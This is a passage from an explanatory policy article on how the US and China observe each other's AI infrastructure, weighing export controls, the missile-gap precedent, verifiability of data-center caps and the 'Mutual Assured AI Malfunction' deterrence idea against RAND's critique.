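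The trade conflict may also be making it harder for each side to monitor the other. On November 16 the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. The chips these companies rented from American cloud providers had been among the easiest for Washington to count. If the rule works, some of that computing will presumably move to data centers in China.

### Is it good that China can see so much?

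One objection to American openness is that it helps China plan. The dates in Anthropic's contracts show roughly when new capacity will arrive, and a Chinese ministry could use them to argue for more money or to time its own projects. That is a real benefit, but a limited one, because China's main problem is a shortage of good chips and knowing Anthropic's delivery schedule doesn't supply any. (Bessent thinks that China's own chips are "probably many years behind".)

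Public information about hardware is even less useful for copying US labs, because building permits and prospectuses don't contain the training methods a Chinese lab would most want.

Targeting is a more serious worry, because the cooling units and gas turbines that make a site easy to measure are outdoors, where they are also easy to hit. But hiding the permits would mostly hinder people who don't have satellites. A military planner needs a site's coordinates more than its construction budget, and China's own satellites can photograph any large building in Texas.

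China might use a visible pause to catch up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would draw level about six months into a US pause, so a two-week pause would use up about 8% of that lead. If Beijing couldn't confirm a pause, it would be less able to exploit it but would also have less reason to pause in return.

Part of the case for openness is that governments may overestimate rivals they can't observe. In the late 1950s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. The supposed "missile gap" influenced an election and the defense budget before satellite photographs helped show, in 1961, that the Soviets had only a handful. A Chinese government that knew nothing about American data centers might make the same kind of mistake.

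Access to good information doesn't guarantee good estimates, though. Chinese officials who relied on CAICT's 2025 blue book would have underestimated the American lead, the opposite of the missile gap error, in which Americans overestimated the Soviet missile force.

Openness also makes some agreements possible to check, depending on what they limit. China could monitor a cap on new data centers fairly well from outside, since clearing land and installing chillers are hard to hide, but it couldn't monitor a cap on training runs this way. The United States would have more trouble checking even the construction cap, because Chinese sites leave fewer public records. Talks might narrow that gap. Former US officials told Chow (2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*) that AI safety talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities, and presumably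 the Chinese delegation learns things too.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang go further in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), arguing that peace depends on rival powers being able to see each other's AI projects. In their view, no great power would let a rival build an AI strong enough to dominate it. The threatened power would sabotage the project first, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and escalating, if necessary, to strikes on data centers. Since each side knows this, neither should try to build such an AI. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It works only if each government can see the other's projects well enough to know when to act, and is able to attack them.

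*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, discusses weaknesses in the comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas AI deterrence would require a country to attack first, based on a guess about what the other side's computers are about to produce. David Abecassis, who later helped draft the agreement with the 10²⁴ limit, argued the same year that deterrence would need clearer red lines, drawn earlier in development.

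Events in the summer of 2026 partly support the critics. Chinese analysts could have found the data centers they would need to attack, but could not have detected the training runs that would give them a reason to attack. If Beijing had been close to ordering sabotage in August, it could not have confirmed from public sources that OpenAI had stopped the work in question, so it might have attacked a project that was already on hold. An inspector inside the building might have prevented that mistake, but better overhead imagery would not have.
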